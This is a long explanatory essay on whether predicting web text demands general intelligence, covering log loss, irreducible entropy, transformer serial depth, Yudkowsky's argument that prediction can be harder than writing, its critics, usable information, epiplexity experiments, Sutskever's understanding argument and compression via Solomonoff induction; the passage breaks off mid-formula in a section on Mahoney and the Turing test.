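# Does predicting internet text require general intelligence?

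## What next-token prediction asks of a model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, it is trained only to predict what comes next in a text from what came before, using an enormous body of writing that comes largely from the web. Systems that began this way can translate, answer exam questions and write working programs, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that the task can demand more than human ability, because some text on the web is harder to predict than to write. A related argument is that accurate prediction requires understanding what the text is about. Others think these systems perform well mostly by learning which words tend to follow which. All of these researchers rely on the same few facts about the task, how it is scored and the network that performs it.

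### The task and its score

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the web text used for some of the tests in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), a token averaged about 4.7 bytes, and a byte is one character of plain English. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. After "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" and almost none to most other tokens. To generate text, a separate routine draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

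Log loss scores a prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.01 loses 6.6 bits. How the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens doesn't affect the score. If the correct token is "delicious" and two models each gave it 0.01, both lose 6.6 bits, even if one expected "tasty" and the other expected "purple". Doubling the probability of the correct token always saves 1 bit, whether it rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1.

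Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss at every position, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the process with another batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, the method that *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) describes for reducing the error between a model and its corpus. The text doesn't need labels, since the next token in the document is the answer. Nobody programs in grammar or arithmetic either. If some internal procedure for arithmetic lowers the loss, and small steps lead to it, training can produce that procedure. But there may be parameter settings with a far lower loss that gradient descent never reaches.

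Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines as 2 to the power of the loss in bits. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 to the correct tokens in a two-token text. Its average loss would be 3.8 bits and its perplexity about 14, as if it had been choosing among 14 equally likely options each time. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token and a perplexity of 50,000. Reducing the average loss by one bit halves the perplexity. Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers measure loss per token and others per character or byte, and a token of several characters generally has a higher loss than a single character.

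### The part of the loss that a better model could remove

Even a perfect predictor loses something on most tokens, because the text so far rarely settles what comes next. Write p for the true distribution of the next token in a given context and q for the model's distribution. The expected log loss then splits exactly in two:

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

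The sums run over every possible next token y. H(p) is the entropy of the text at that point, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. It is called irreducible entropy because it does not depend on the model, and no model's expected loss can be lower. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true probabilities. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the expected number of additional bits needed to encode events from one distribution with a code built for another.

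Suppose that after "The food was" the true probabilities are 0.5 for "delicious" and 0.25 each for "bland" and "expensive". The entropy of this distribution is 1.5 bits. A model that swaps the probabilities of "delicious" and "expensive" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the true distribution, regardless of how well humans predict the next word.

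A model can be well calibrated and still have a large divergence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token. It is perfectly calibrated, because tokens to which it assigns 5 percent probability appear 5 percent of the time, but it misses everything the context reveals about the next token.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on one word does not show how much of it was unavoidable entropy. A long passage usually occurs only once, so its true distribution of continuations is an idealization that nobody can look up. Averages over large samples do allow estimates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the entropy floor for web text from August 2026 at 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. At 4.7 bytes per token, the central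 figure is roughly 2.15 bits per token, a perplexity between 4 and 5. If the estimate is right, an ideal predictor of the web would still face, on average, the equivalent of four or five equally likely continuations at each token. They call their uncertainty about this floor the most important limitation of their results.

Entropy in this sense doesn't measure how much computation a prediction takes. Some text is fully determined by what precedes it and still looks random to any predictor with limited computing power. In cryptography, for example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string contains only k bits of entropy, but no algorithm that runs in a reasonable (technically, polynomial) time can distinguish it from coin flips by more than a negligible margin.

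Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define a second quantity, time-bounded entropy, to cover such cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It is the expected log loss of the program that minimizes its own length plus its expected log loss, among all programs that can assign probabilities within a given time limit. They prove that the time-bounded entropy of the generator's output is close to n bits if such generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume. A predictor with limited time therefore has nearly as high a loss on this output as it would on pure noise.

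The web has plainer examples, such as a large number followed by its prime factors. This loss comes from computational difficulty, meaning that the preceding text determines the answer but the predictor cannot compute it. It belongs to the divergence term in the formula, since a predictor with enough computation could remove it. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from noise. If no existing model has made progress on a class of tokens, extrapolating from those models' losses will tend to count the loss on those tokens as entropy.

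### One pass, or many

The time limit on a language model is unusually strict. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which text passes through a stack of layers. One run through the stack, from input to next-token probabilities, is called a forward pass. At each layer, the network updates an internal vector for every position in the text, using information from earlier positions in the layer below. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and it stays the same whether the next token is the second half of "Washington" or the result of a long calculation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that in a model with L layers, information travels at most L steps within a pass.

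This limits the length of a chain of dependent operations much more than the total amount of computation. A model can do a thousand separate sums in parallel, but not a thousand sums that each need the previous result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the transformer as capable of vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation. Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that much of the text on the web took people hours or days to write, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got".

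A model can do more serial computation if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so writing T tokens gives it T passes in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T such steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T, a network of T simple logic gates, can solve. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. During ordinary training on web text, the model also can't write out its own intermediate steps. It must assign probabilities to the author's next token immediately, using whatever steps the author wrote down.

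A model with only this training is called a base model. It only continues text, and a list of further questions may be a good continuation of a user's question. Products such as ChatGPT have also gone through post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model on sample dialogues, apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is based on which answers people prefer, and reinforce successful attempts at tasks. A post-trained model still outputs a distribution over next tokens, but much of the scoring no longer compares that distribution with text that somebody wrote.

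One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the abilities of a model trained purely on human text an "academic" question by 2024, because developers now add so much else. That seems too quick, since the additions start from a base model and how much they depend on it is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that "next-token predictor" describes a model's job, and that people are predictors of their next sensation at the same level of description. How a model does that job remains an open question.

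### General intelligence, and three separate claims

General intelligence here means competence across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The term does not imply consciousness or require human-level ability. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is close to this one. It describes a system with "a general scope" that generalizes well across goals and contexts.

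In 2019, the researcher François Chollet proposed a rival definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills given what it already knows and has experienced. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the model any general ability to reason. This difference matters for models trained on much of the web. By the working definition, good results on a wide range of tasks are evidence of generality as long as some of the tasks are really new, whereas by Chollet's definition the judgment also depends on how much practice the model needed.

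People who argue about whether prediction leads to general intelligence often run together three claims that can come apart.

The *no-ceiling claim*, which is only about the loss, is that next-token prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. If the web contains any text on which the best human predictor falls short of the true distribution, a better predictor would score better there. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games posted on the web between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would have a lower loss on those games than one that could not. The article adds that the architecture may be unable to implement a good chess engine at all, but that the argument does not depend on whether it can.

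The *requirement claim* is that near-perfect prediction would require general intelligence. Gwern Branwen (2020) states it strongly in *The Scaling Hypothesis*: "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction." This is a much stronger claim than that there is no ceiling. The ability to factor large numbers, for example, would lower the loss, but it is extremely narrow. The web might in principle reward many such abilities that have little in common, so anyone who makes the requirement claim needs to argue that it does not.

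The *acquisition claim* is that the predictors people actually train acquire general intelligence. Branwen himself asked how anyone could show that a real model would reach a low enough loss, since it might need more text than exists or might use its capacity on surface detail. He took the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a sign that these worries were misplaced. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post saw "literally no reason" to think that existing architectures could ever predict that well. Another replied that Yudkowsky had not predicted near-perfect predictors and was only rebutting people who say that a model cannot surpass humans because it merely imitates their text. Yudkowsky described his aim in much the same way elsewhere in the discussion, so he was defending the no-ceiling claim rather than the acquisition claim that the critic attacked.

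The acquisition claim does not depend on the requirement claim either. Training might produce broad competence long before predictions are close to perfect, because that was the easiest way to lower the loss at that point. Whether this happened is a question about particular trained models, which we can answer only by studying their behavior and internal workings. The no-ceiling claim needs only suitable examples of text, and someone who believes that word statistics explain everything today's models do can still accept it.

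## The case that predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued in April 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that a language model has to predict the text, not produce something similar. He was responding to the view that a model can't become more capable than the people whose writing it learned from, because a model trained to imitate human text would seem to have no use for an ability that no human has.

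### The argument in steps

The post is mostly a string of examples and doesn't number its premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Training scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, not on whether it could write something equally human-looking.
2. People can write a token without being able to predict it from the text before it, because they may have private knowledge, hours to think or a free choice.
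3. Some text on the web contains evidence about its own continuation that no human reader could fully use.
4. A model that made better use of this evidence would have a lower loss.
5. Therefore, the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability.

By the definition of log loss, using evidence better lowers the expected loss. The premise that the web contains evidence humans cannot use does need support, and Yudkowsky's examples provide it.

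He contrasts prediction with the task of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. To fool a discriminator with a list of numbers and their prime factors, the first network could pick the primes, multiply them and print the product first. Writing is easier because the writer can work things out in a convenient order and print them in another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected in a comment that a GAN that had to continue a given text would face an even harder task than a predictor. This seems right, because once the product is on the page, the network can no longer choose the primes, and unlike a predictor, it can't spread probability over several answers.

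### What the writer has and the predictor lacks

Scientists can report the results of an experiment without being able to predict them, because they have already run it. Someone who has read only the paper's introduction and methods has to predict the results from knowledge of the field. Similarly, a reporter already knows what happened that day, but someone predicting the article may not. Nobody knows how much of the loss on such passages a better predictor could remove. A good scientist will anticipate more results than a poor one, but some results depend on chance or on facts the text never mentions. The loss on those is entropy, which no predictor can remove.

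*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, gives a medical version of this argument that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors are recording cases of a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors can record what they see without understanding the disease, but a model that predicted their records accurately would need something like a theory of it. Word association would help somewhat, because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. Each further regularity the model learned about the disease would lower its loss a little, even before it had a full theory.

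Yudkowsky also argues that an imitator of human writing could make mistakes of its own about as often as people do, but a predictor has to anticipate which mistake a particular writer will make. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to play his errors on stage without being as error-prone herself. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that errors are either systematic or random. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may be to run the same faulty process that produced it, in which case the predictor is copying the writer after all. He thought predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. Typing errors may fall in between. *Implications of predicting the next token*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, points out that a model could predict typos better if it knew the difference between a QWERTY and a Dvorak keyboard, even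 though the typist isn't thinking about the layout when making the typo.

People write some text slowly, but a model must predict it in one forward pass per token. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that took someone an hour to write. Kulveit and another commenter objected that people can also rap on the spot, but a proof or a heavily revised essay would also work as an example.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up random words on request and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing "mongo" takes no special ability. A mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a probability of 20 percent, losing only 2.3 bits on the word, would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well, perhaps from reading everything they ever posted online. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that GPT-4 could do this. Kulveit thought the example led into the realm of "weird and incomprehensible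 Gods", and that a smart predictor with limited resources wouldn't spend them on nonsense strings.

Another problem with the "mongo" example is that it assumes the speaker's earlier words contain enough evidence to justify a probability of 20 percent. If the choice depended on a passing brain state that left no trace in any text, most of the loss would be entropy. The factoring example does not have this problem.

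### The factoring example

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors with the smaller one first. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them and writes "3233, 53, 61". The predictor sees 3233 first. To find the factors, it could divide by each prime in turn until it reaches 53, the sixteenth prime, whereas the writer did a single multiplication.

The gap is much wider with large primes. Suppose the writer picks two random 512-bit primes, each about 154 decimal digits long. A computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. About 1 in 355 numbers of this size is prime, which leaves roughly 2^511 / 355, or 2^502, candidates. A predictor that can't factor has to spread its probability over nearly all of them, so it loses about 500 bits on the first prime, almost as much as if it guessed every digit at random. The second prime adds almost no loss, because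 the predictor can find it by dividing the product by the first.

If the writer prints the two primes before the product, multiplication is enough. The primes themselves still cost about 1,000 bits, but this loss is entropy, since the writer chose them at random. In round numbers, the total loss on one entry of the list is:

| Order on the page | Predictor with unlimited computation | Predictor that can't factor |
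|---|---|---|
| Primes, then product | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Product, then primes | 1,000 bits | 1,500 bits |

The unlimited predictor loses the same amount either way, because entropy adds up to the same total in any order. The other predictor loses an extra 500 bits when the product comes first, entirely because of computational difficulty. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, but no one knows a fast method for numbers of this size on an ordinary computer, and widely used encryption depends on that.

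Yudkowsky's other example from cryptography is a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, in this case 256 bits, and is designed to prevent anyone from working backward from the string to the text. The writer of such a page only has to run the function forward. The difficulty of predicting the text from the hash depends on the text. If it is a common password, a predictor with enough computation could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match, without finding any flaw in the function. If it is long and unusual, there are too many candidates for this to work.

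*Implications of predicting the next token* describes a range of prediction tasks, from a teenager repeating one word in a forum post at the easy end to reversing SHA-256 at the hard end. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is much nearer the easy end. When a page prints Base64 followed by the decoded text, the model can decode it using a fixed table, without any search. The web already contains these exercises, so researchers didn't have to design them.

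### Information for a limited predictor

Shannon's information theory, which supplies the usual definition of entropy, assumes a predictor with unlimited computation, so it can't tell the two orders apart. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that assumption with an explicit set V of predictors that someone is able to use. Their measure of uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor f in V can reach on Y after seeing X:

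H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

(Strictly, it is the infimum, since no single best predictor may exist.) The usable information that X carries about Y is the reduction in this loss from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, these formulas give Shannon's quantities. With a smaller V, two of Shannon's laws fail. One is that processing a message can never increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues give the counterexample of a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. The encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text does, but a language-processing program can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. Decryption therefore increases the information the program can use.

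Usable information can also be asymmetric. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, the input of such a function carries far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input. For example, a 1,024-bit product of two primes holds about 500 bits of Shannon information about the smaller prime, but only a few usable bits for a predictor that can't factor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses this framework, and notes that the usable amount also depends on a predictor's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends toward. How hard the web is to predict therefore depends on the predictor.

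Finzi and colleagues proved a version of the result about order for their time-bounded entropy, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are one-way functions that rearrange the set of all n-bit strings. The total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output comes before the input than in the other order, by an amount that grows faster than log n. This guarantee is much weaker than the 500 bits in the factoring example, but it doesn't depend on intuition about any particular problem. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbors. The models reached the entropy floor when they predicted the final row from the starting row, but stayed above it when they predicted the starting row from the final row.

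### Whether the predictor needs more than the writer had

A higher loss shows that prediction is harder, but not that a good predictor must contain anything the writer lacked, since it might only need to run longer. To address this, Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, the length in bits of the program whose expected loss gives the time-bounded entropy. It measures how much structure a predictor with limited computing time can extract from the data. Pure noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome.

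The best predictor of some data may have to be more complex than the process that produced it, even though that process is a perfect model of itself. This is because running a process forward is different from computing how likely a given output was. For example, the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterward, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to infer it from the clues.

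Finzi and colleagues built two small versions of this situation. In one, a program drew a starting row of 32 random bits, ran four steps of rule 30 on it, and printed the row without its first h bits, followed by the result. The model had to predict the result. Its loss settled at h bits, which is the true entropy, since 2^h starting rows remain possible. The computation it needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying every possible starting row and discarding those that disagree with the output so far. The program that wrote the data does no such search. The estimated epiplexity was higher with a few bits hidden than with none.

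The other experiment used random sequences built from eight symbols, with a table giving the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. The program printed the table with some of the symbols' probabilities missing, then a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the full table. The best predictor looks up the probabilities it can see and estimates the missing ones from the sequence. The trained model's loss matched the theoretical loss for doing both, although the program that produced the data only looked up probabilities. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table, rather than all or none of it, was missing.

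So a predictor can need more structure, meaning a longer program, than the process it predicts, at least in these constructed cases. A longer program isn't the same as greater intelligence. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much more structure a predictor can need, even if it has more time than the generator had, but they haven't proved it. The amount needed also depends on the predictor's time limit. They trained transformers to predict many steps of rule 54, which produces moving patterns. The models that had to give the final row directly acquired more and more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better with a much shorter program, probably because it had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly.

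A chess experiment in the same paper comes closer to text on the web. The researchers trained transformers on games from the website Lichess in two formats. In one, the moves came first, so the model could work out the final position by replaying them. In the other, the final position came first, and the model had to infer how the players had reached it. This second format was harder and led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the model trained on the harder format did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side had the better position. Making harder predictions seems to have given it a better grasp of the board, though the researchers warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

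### Objections to comparing the task with a human

Kulveit agreed that predicting web text doesn't stop at human ability. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he objected mainly to Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also makes predictions, constantly guessing its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a close but inexact analogue of next-token training. Kulveit argued that predicting sensory input perfectly would be as hard as predicting the web perfectly, because both kinds of data depend on the whole universe. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on detecting the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the outcomes of vast numbers of particle collisions.

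Kulveit called "harder than being a human" a "type error" because it compares a task with a creature. One could set a level of performance for each side, but he argued that the comparison then isn't very informative. Functioning as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the web almost perfectly. At the level GPT-4 reached, neither task ranks as harder, because a human and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task. Similarly, Kulveit's phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, but this doesn't make the phone more capable than him in general.

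Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that it would be false to call the task harder than everything a human brain could be said to attempt. Kulveit accepted the conclusion but still thought that parts of the post didn't support it. Another commenter pointed out that on this weaker reading, the claim is true of practically any task, including playing chess and computing digits of pi, but that many people still get this wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that he intended this reading, which makes the claim defensible but much less specific to text.

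Christiano objected, in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that the difficulty of perfect performance is weak evidence about a model that is nowhere near it. He granted that perfect loss on the task GPT-4 trained on is "obviously much harder than being a human", and that training on this loss could produce "wildly superhuman systems". But he thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than doing the human task as well as humans do. He compared it to a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a player who wins a third of the time is doing no better than chance.

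A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on chess games between humans would learn to play like a human, and Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, he argued, a good enough predictor would produce superhuman moves when prompted with a statement that White wins.

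Naming the winner would improve a model's play, but by less than Shlomi's reply suggests. Even an ideal predictor, told that White wins, would weight each of White's moves by how often people play it and how often White goes on to win. If two moves were equally popular and led to wins 60 and 30 percent of the time, the better one would be only twice as likely, so the model would still often choose the weaker one. More generally, the training loss can reward abilities that don't show in what a model writes. Yudkowsky's actress, for example, is a better speaker than the man she plays, but she has to reproduce his mistakes to play him faithfully.

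### How far the argument reaches

The argument establishes the no-ceiling claim, that next-token prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. One kind of text is enough to establish this, and factoring problems qualify. So do games between chess engines, which titotal's example deliberately excludes. Kulveit, the most thorough of the critics, called it "clearly true" that the task has no upper limit of difficulty.

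Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish that near-perfect prediction would take general intelligence, because factoring numbers and cracking hashes are narrow skills. Scientific results and medical records involve much broader knowledge, but his examples don't show whether predicting them well takes a general ability or a large collection of separate ones.

The acquisition claim, that real models gain general intelligence through training, gets even less support. *Implications of predicting the next token* infers the model's abilities directly from its task. It explains GPT's general intelligence by the fact that training rewards calibrated guesses about any pattern that might appear on the web. But training also rewards reversing SHA-256, and there is no sign that any model has learned to do it. Kulveit made this point with lottery numbers. People would profit from predicting them, but you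 can infer almost nothing from that about what people can do.

One defender of the post on LessWrong read it as a claim about the loss gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. He argued that at the human level, the gradient visibly points toward greater ability. It almost certainly doesn't point toward factoring large numbers, because training proceeds by small improvements and no one knows of a small change that would make an ordinary language model slightly better at factoring 1,024-bit numbers. Finzi and colleagues proved something similar for the output of pseudorandom generators, which has almost no epiplexity for any predictor limited to polynomial time. Such a predictor has a high loss on this output but almost nothing to learn from it. The examples that most clearly prove there is no ceiling are therefore among the least likely to make a model more capable.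 Disease records and chess positions prove less, but a model can learn from them gradually.

Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different and harder. One reviewer noted that only the difference, not the difficulty, seems relevant to that conclusion. Kulveit thought that limited resources could push a predictor toward either human methods or very alien ones. Christiano expected models to think in ways very unlike humans, but he asked whether a model would predict the outcome of a news story directly or by predicting how a person would reason about it step by step, which the loss function doesn't determine. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people wrote down. He expected this to stop mattering for a nearly perfect predictor, but thought that AI would transform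 the world well before anyone built one.

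## The case that accurate prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known argument that accurate prediction takes more than a set of narrow skills. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

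Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that people write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network that compressed the statistics of text well enough would have to capture those causes. He argued that it could then predict how a person with far greater insight than any real person would behave. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

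That last step goes beyond the claim about understanding, and it has the same weakness as prompting a chess model with a statement that White wins. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that even a predictor that has the answer will give it only if it is one of the most likely continuations.

### The detective and the professor

Sutskever gave his main example in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive on 15 March 2023 (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. Sutskever argued that a model's understanding of the book increases as it gets better at predicting that name. He called text "a projection of the world" and thought that accurate prediction gives a network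 a world model, an internal representation of whatever the text describes.

Suppose a detective novel has eight suspects and the next word is the culprit's name. A model that considers them equally likely loses 3 bits on the name, and one that has identified the culprit loses almost nothing. But a model could reduce its loss somewhat without following the plot, because crime writers rarely choose the most obvious suspect and the training data may include reviews that give away the ending. The example is therefore convincing only if the model assigns high probability to the culprit in many books that its training data doesn't discuss.

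The blog New Savanna's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024) objects that a machine with access only to a stream of tokens has no way to discover the reality behind them. Sutskever had partly answered this in the Nvidia conversation. He said that networks trained only on text know that red is more like orange than blue, because information about the visible world slowly leaks into what people write. He also cited a 2017 OpenAI experiment. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million unlabeled Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, because this helped it predict the text. The experiment shows that prediction can teach a network about something behind the words, but a reviewer's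 mood is easy to detect from word choice. Sutskever was more cautious about reasoning, and thought it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a second example that leaves less room for shortcuts. A physics student interviews an old professor, who thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the professor's silent thoughts, which depend on how the professor understands the question and applies their knowledge of physics. If a model can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, the argument goes, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

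Whether the model needs to understand physics depends on how accurately it must predict. An answer of 200 tokens consists mostly of ordinary grammar, standard vocabulary and the professor's habits of speech, with perhaps only five tokens carrying the new idea. A model that has learned only what is in the textbooks could predict the other 195 nearly as well as a physicist would, and its average loss would be only slightly higher. The example makes a good case that predicting those five tokens requires understanding physics, but it doesn't show that a model with a low average loss has that understanding.

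### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Sutskever talked about compression because any predictor can serve as a compressor. The usual method is arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual token's part, and repeats this within that part for each later token.

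Suppose that after "The food was", a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "delicious" and 0.25 each to "bland" and "expensive". "Delicious" gets the numbers from 0 to 0.5, "bland" those from 0.5 to 0.75, and "expensive" those from 0.75 to 1. The text continues with "bland", so the encoder keeps the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. The model then assigns 0.5 to a period and 0.25 each to "and" and "but". The next word is "but", so the encoder keeps the last quarter of the interval, from 0.6875 to 0.75. Every binary fraction that begins 0.1011 lies in that range, so the code for "bland but" is 1011.

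The code has 4 bits, and the model's log loss on the two words is also 4 bits, 2 for each. They match because each token shrinks the interval by a factor equal to its probability. The recipient recovers the text by running the same model and checking which token's part of the interval contains the number. If the arithmetic is exact, the code for a text of any length is less than 2 bits longer than the total log loss. Lowering a language model's loss is therefore the same as making it a better compressor.

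A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a token to a file makes the compressed version n bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that token a probability of 2^−n. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to generate images with gzip, a common file-compression program. They gave it the first half of each row of pixels and had it generate the rest. The results were much noisier than those of a large language model.

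### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that could learn any pattern a computer can produce. It combines the predictions of every possible prediction program, and gives more weight to shorter programs. If program q is ℓ(q) bits long and assigns probability q(x) to a text x, the combined probability is

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

where the sum runs over all the programs. No term in the sum is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives, for every program q,

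−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Let q be the shortest program that gives the true probabilities of the source, and let ℓ(q) be its length in bits. However long the text is, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of q by at most ℓ(q) bits. The expected excess equals the divergence of the predictor from the true probabilities, summed over all tokens. If the shortest program for the web were a billion bits long, the excess over 10 trillion tokens would average at most 0.0001 bits per token.

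This explains why people connect compression with understanding. The predictor never receives a description of the source, but its loss is at most ℓ(q) bits higher than if it had been given one. However, a program for the web might be extremely long, because it would have to contain a great deal of history, geography and gossip as well as general laws, and that would make the guarantee weak. The bound also limits only the loss, so two programs that give the same probabilities satisfy it equally well, even if only one simulates the events described.

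No computer can run this predictor. It would have to include programs that never finish, and no general method can identify them. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives a short proof that a closely related quantity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, can't be computed either. If a program could compute this length, you could write a program much shorter than 10,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program has at least 10,000 bits. Your program would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

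Limiting program length and running time makes a similar problem solvable, but the time needed doubles with each extra bit of program length. Even a limit of a thousand bits, the length of a couple of sentences, would make the search take far too long. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zeros encrypted with the password "foobar". Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict this file almost perfectly, because a very short program produces it, but to a practical predictor it looks as random as the output of a pseudorandom generator. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the bound about a transformer, which has a fixed size, searches by gradient descent and never considers most programs.

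### Mahoney on the Turing test

Mahoney argued that for ordinary language, ideal compression would be enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He assumed at first that the judge and the person share one probability distribution P over everything people might write. A machine that could compute P for any string could answer a question q by choosing each answer a with probability

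P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

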